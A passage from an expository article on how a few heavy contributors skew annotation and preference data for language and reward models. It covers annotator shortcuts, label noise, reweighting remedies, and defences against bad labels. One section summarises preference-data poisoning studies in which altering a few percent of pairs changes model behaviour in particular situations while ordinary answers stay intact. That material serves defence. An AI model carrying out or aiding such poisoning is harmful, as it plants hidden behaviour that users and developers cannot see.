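The formula also assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to how much they contribute. If the core contributors are mostly young programmers who like technical detail, the average will be biased toward their tastes. A cap reduces this bias only if the other contributors have different tastes.

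### Models that recognise the writer

A model can also learn the habits of individual contributors and use them as shortcuts. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* by training BERT, a language model from 2018, on each of three datasets written by paid workers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

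| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share from the five busiest writers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without the writer's ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change on groups of unseen writers (percentage points) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

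Accuracy rose on all three datasets when the model also received a code identifying the writer, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The code contains no information about the subject matter, so it can help only if a writer's habits are related to the answers. For example, a writer might usually make the correct option the longest.

The model could often identify the writer from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 to 0.91 at recognising the five busiest CommonsenseQA writers, and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. It scored below 0.5 for the busiest MNLI writers.

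Geva and colleagues tested whether models generalize to new writers by picking five groups of five less active writers from each dataset. For each group, they trained a model on everyone else's examples, tested it on the group's, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points across the five groups. The exact size of the largest drop is unreliable because it comes from only about 44 questions and varied a lot between runs, but drops this big in all five groups are hard to dismiss as noise.

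Accuracy could also be lower because some people write harder questions. To test this, the researchers held out one of the most prolific writers at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few extra examples wouldn't help this much if the questions were just hard, so accuracy had probably been low because the model hadn't learned the writer's habits.

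In MNLI, moving examples made almost no difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and its more even spread of writers both made the model more robust. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but a follow-up could cut MNLI down to the size of OpenBookQA, once with a few dominant writers and once without.

Preference data could have the same problem when the person who writes a prompt also picks the better response, as on Chatbot Arena. A reward model might recognise a frequent user's style of prompt and learn what that user likes. This would improve its test scores without making it better at predicting other people's preferences.

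### Tests on newer models

Llama 3 8B, a much newer and larger language model than BERT, behaves similarly. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained it on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, covering five subjective tasks such as judging politeness and offensiveness. Their model adds a layer that predicts ratings to a language model, a design also common in reward models.

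Giving the model a code for each rater improved its predictions considerably, more than giving it the rater's age, gender, race and education. Neither helped with raters absent from the training data. The gains from demographics came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which identifies a person much as a code does. The raters judged texts but did not write them, so a model can learn individual habits from judgments as well as from writing.

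Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) ran the closest test on preference data in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained a small reward model on choices from 25 different subsets of the people in a dataset, then compared how well it predicted a person's choices with and without that person in the training data.

In Community Alignment, Meta's paid dataset, the reward model did much worse on people it hadn't been trained on whose education ended at secondary school or earlier. Almost all of them came from the second recruitment wave, which the organisers added to reach such groups. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model memorised the recruitment wave, because these people did not differ from the others in their English or their topics. Alternatively, their preferences might have differed in ways the model couldn't infer from everyone else's. In either case, leaving them out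 of training made the model worse at predicting what they wanted.

No individual dominated that dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues, the busiest person completed 249 conversations, roughly 0.3% of the data, so a cap on individual contributions would have changed nothing. A project can still have too few contributors from a particular group even when the work is spread evenly among individuals.

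*PAFO* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority group's preferences, and continues the training on minority data to produce a second, specialised model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) varied the minority's share in a simulation where the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. Learning what the two groups had in common improved the minority's average score, and also the majority's at every minority share. This is encouraging, but each simulated group followed one fixed rule and the two rules overlapped, whereas real groups may want incompatible things.

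### Does contributing more make a model match you?

If heavy contributors shape a model, it should presumably predict them best. Two studies from 2026 found otherwise.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms that predict individuals' ratings on 46 English datasets. People who disagreed more with other raters were harder to predict. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added about 0.025 to the squared error, as a fraction of the squared rating range. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference.

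In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) studied whose judgments of offensive content were most like those of four Llama and Qwen models. They built a profile of each model from cases where it chose a label that no human had chosen, then looked for the annotators with the most similar profiles. The largest group of annotators was 169 Sub-Saharan African men aged 18 to 30. When the model profiles came from three other datasets, only 21% to 22% of these men were in the quarter of annotators most similar to the models, a smaller share than in any other group.

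The gap is small enough that chance could have produced it. About 36 of the group's members were in the closest quarter, and about 42 would have been if the group were typical. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the annotators, the result also varied by model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the group was slightly above average at 27%.

Lai and colleagues argue that recruiting more people from a group is not enough to make models match its views. But they only prompted the models and did not train them on this pool, so its composition could not influence them. The finding is better evidence about what models absorb from their original training text than about what happens when a developer trains on skewed data.

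The result from Lowmanstone and colleagues does involve training, and it fits the variance argument better than it first appears to. An algorithm can predict the preferences of someone with common tastes from other people's labels, so that person's own labels add little. It can't do this for someone with rare tastes. But ordinary reward-model training pools the labels, and the people who supply most of them largely determine which tastes count as common. A few core contributors could therefore make everyone who shares their tastes look easy to predict.

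The study is also correlational, and people who give many labels may differ in other ways from those who give few. *CoPL* (2025) varied the number of labels from new users and found that more labels generally made predictions for those users more accurate. So a person's labels can still help a model learn that person's tastes, even if heavy contributors are no easier to predict on average.

### How many bad labels does it take?

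Skew also increases the damage that a careless or hostile core contributor can do. In the running example, one core contributor supplies 5% of the labels.

Random errors at that level do little harm. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a model on simulated preferences with error rates from 5% to 50% and measured how often its answers beat those it gave before preference training. Adding 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at 45%.

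*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) similarly reports that a reward model's score on a standard test fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when random labels replaced a quarter of the data, and to 0.757 when they replaced half. Randomizing half the labels reverses only about a quarter of them when each label is a choice between two answers.

The damage is easy to miss, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that reversing 10% of the labels in Anthropic's HH dataset lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing 16% halved the typical gap between the scores that the smaller of two models gave to better and worse answers. Halving the gap in the larger model took 33%.

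The Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this shrinkage. If 95% of people prefer answer A and 16% of the labels are reversed at random, only about 80% of the recorded votes favour A, and the gap between the answers' scores falls from 2.9 to about 1.4. The order of the answers should stay the same, but when Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, which depends only on their order, the picks got worse as more labels were reversed. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, yet the reward model still gave them higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. It was partly ranking answers by length.

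Errors on close comparisons did the most harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is a problem for preference data because people are most likely to click carelessly or change their minds when two answers seem about equally good.

Wu also showed that people can hold their choices weakly. Fifty paid participants picked the better of two answers and then explained why, but in some trials the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. A written explanation is therefore weaker evidence of a considered preference than it seems, although it still shows that somebody read the text.

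Deliberately altered data can have an effect at much lower levels. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models after altering 3% or 5% of their preference pairs. Nearly all the models changed their behaviour in particular situations, while their ordinary answers usually stayed almost the same. In the 3% test, the average size of the change ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently safer. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which altering 0.5% or less of the pairs was enough.

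In the running example, a single hostile core contributor's share of the data would match or exceed all of these levels. A cap of 1,000 labels would reduce that share to 1.7% of the remaining data, below the 3% that Fu and colleagues used but well above 0.5%. So a cap helps against one bad contributor, but it can't replace checking what people submit.

### Defences against bad labels

General precautions against overfitting are not enough. Gao and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from changing too much during training, did not protect against noise and sometimes made the results worse. Filtering the comparisons by confidence helped with some kinds of noise. In one test by Fu and colleagues, a training method designed for noisy labels reduced the average effect of altered data only from 30.0 to 28.6 points, while another method, meant to reduce overfitting,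 lowered it to 22.7.

Another approach is to estimate the chance that each label is reversed. The training method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this, and it held up better than standard methods as the share of reversed labels grew. On real data, though, a label that looks reversed may come from someone with unusual preferences. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the pairs in the HH dataset are noisy, but some of those pairs probably reflect honest disagreement.

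Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate in advance how much reversing each pair's label could shift the training, without guessing who is wrong. The size of the shift depends on how different the two answers are, whichever one won. Their method then removes the K most influential pairs, or gives them less weight, where K is the largest number of bad labels the developer expects.

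For a simplified class of models, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far K reversed labels can move the result from what training on clean data would give. The method also removes good pairs, even when there has been no attack. It may leave in many of the close comparisons that mattered most in Wu's experiment, because two equally good answers can also be very similar. However, it treats minority tastes more fairly than a filter based on disagreement, because it doesn't depend on who voted with the majority.

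### Remedies for skew

The running example gives a rough comparison of ways to limit core contributors.

| Treatment of the 100,000 labels | Labels used | Effective number of contributors | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100,000 | 40 | 0.00254 |
| Cap each person at 1,000 labels | 60,000 | 287 | 0.00036 |
| Keep everything, but count each core label as a fifth | 100,000 | 287 | 0.00036 |
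| Give every person equal weight | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.00012 |

Reweighting works at least as well as a cap and discards no labels. It is also kinder to volunteers, because a site that caps contributions during collection has to tell its most dedicated people to stop. A project that keeps all the labels and applies the weights during training can also change the weights later.

Equal weight for everyone looks best here because even the less active people gave about 50 labels each. Many real projects have a lot of visitors who leave one or two labels, and equal weight would give those noisy labels far too much influence. With the variances in this example, the best weight for the average of a person with n labels is n/(n + 10), where 10 is the noise variance divided by the variance between people. Someone with one label gets a weight of 0.09, someone with 50 gets 0.83 and someone with 5,000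 gets almost 1. Tournesol's weight of R/(R + 3) has the same form, and would be ideal if the noise variance were three times the variance between people. A project could estimate both variances by showing some items to several people and some items twice to the same person.

Weighting people by reliability is riskier. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes reversing the labels of annotators who consistently oppose the rest, but warns that this could override valid minority preferences. Dropping the worst annotators can also require a partly arbitrary cut-off. In the PluriHarms ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found a continuous range of inconsistency, with no gap between good and bad annotators.

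Testing a model only on data from people who didn't contribute to its training data reveals some of the harm from skew, though it doesn't reduce the skew. Geva and colleagues recommend this split, and Verhoeven and colleagues also advise holding out whole groups of users. The effect on the score can be small. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), letting the same authors appear in both sets raised the score by only about 0.7 points, compared with the double-digit drops in OpenBookQA. A project therefore has to measure the effect on its own data, which is impossible if one person supplied everything, as with Aya's Zulu data.

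All these remedies depend on knowing which labels came from the same person, and few preference datasets include this information. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets have several people judge each item and also keep each person's labels. PRISM never has two people rate the same item, and HelpSteer2, another public dataset, gives combined scores with no annotator codes.

Publishing a code for each contributor would solve the problem but reduce privacy. The project could reveal less by randomly assigning each person to one of ten groups and publishing only the group number with each label. Developers could then train on nine groups and test on the tenth, with no contributor in both sets. The project could also add a rounded weight to each label so that developers could correct for skew without seeing anyone's full record.

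Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies directly on volunteer preference data, or to have measured how much skew harms a reward model trained on it. Researchers could start with Community Alignment, which identifies its annotators, and train one reward model on comparisons from the most active annotators and another on the same number of comparisons from many more annotators. They could then test both models on annotators whose comparisons were in neither training set. Paid annotators may differ from volunteers, but the experiment would show how much the number of people matters when the number of labels is fixed.
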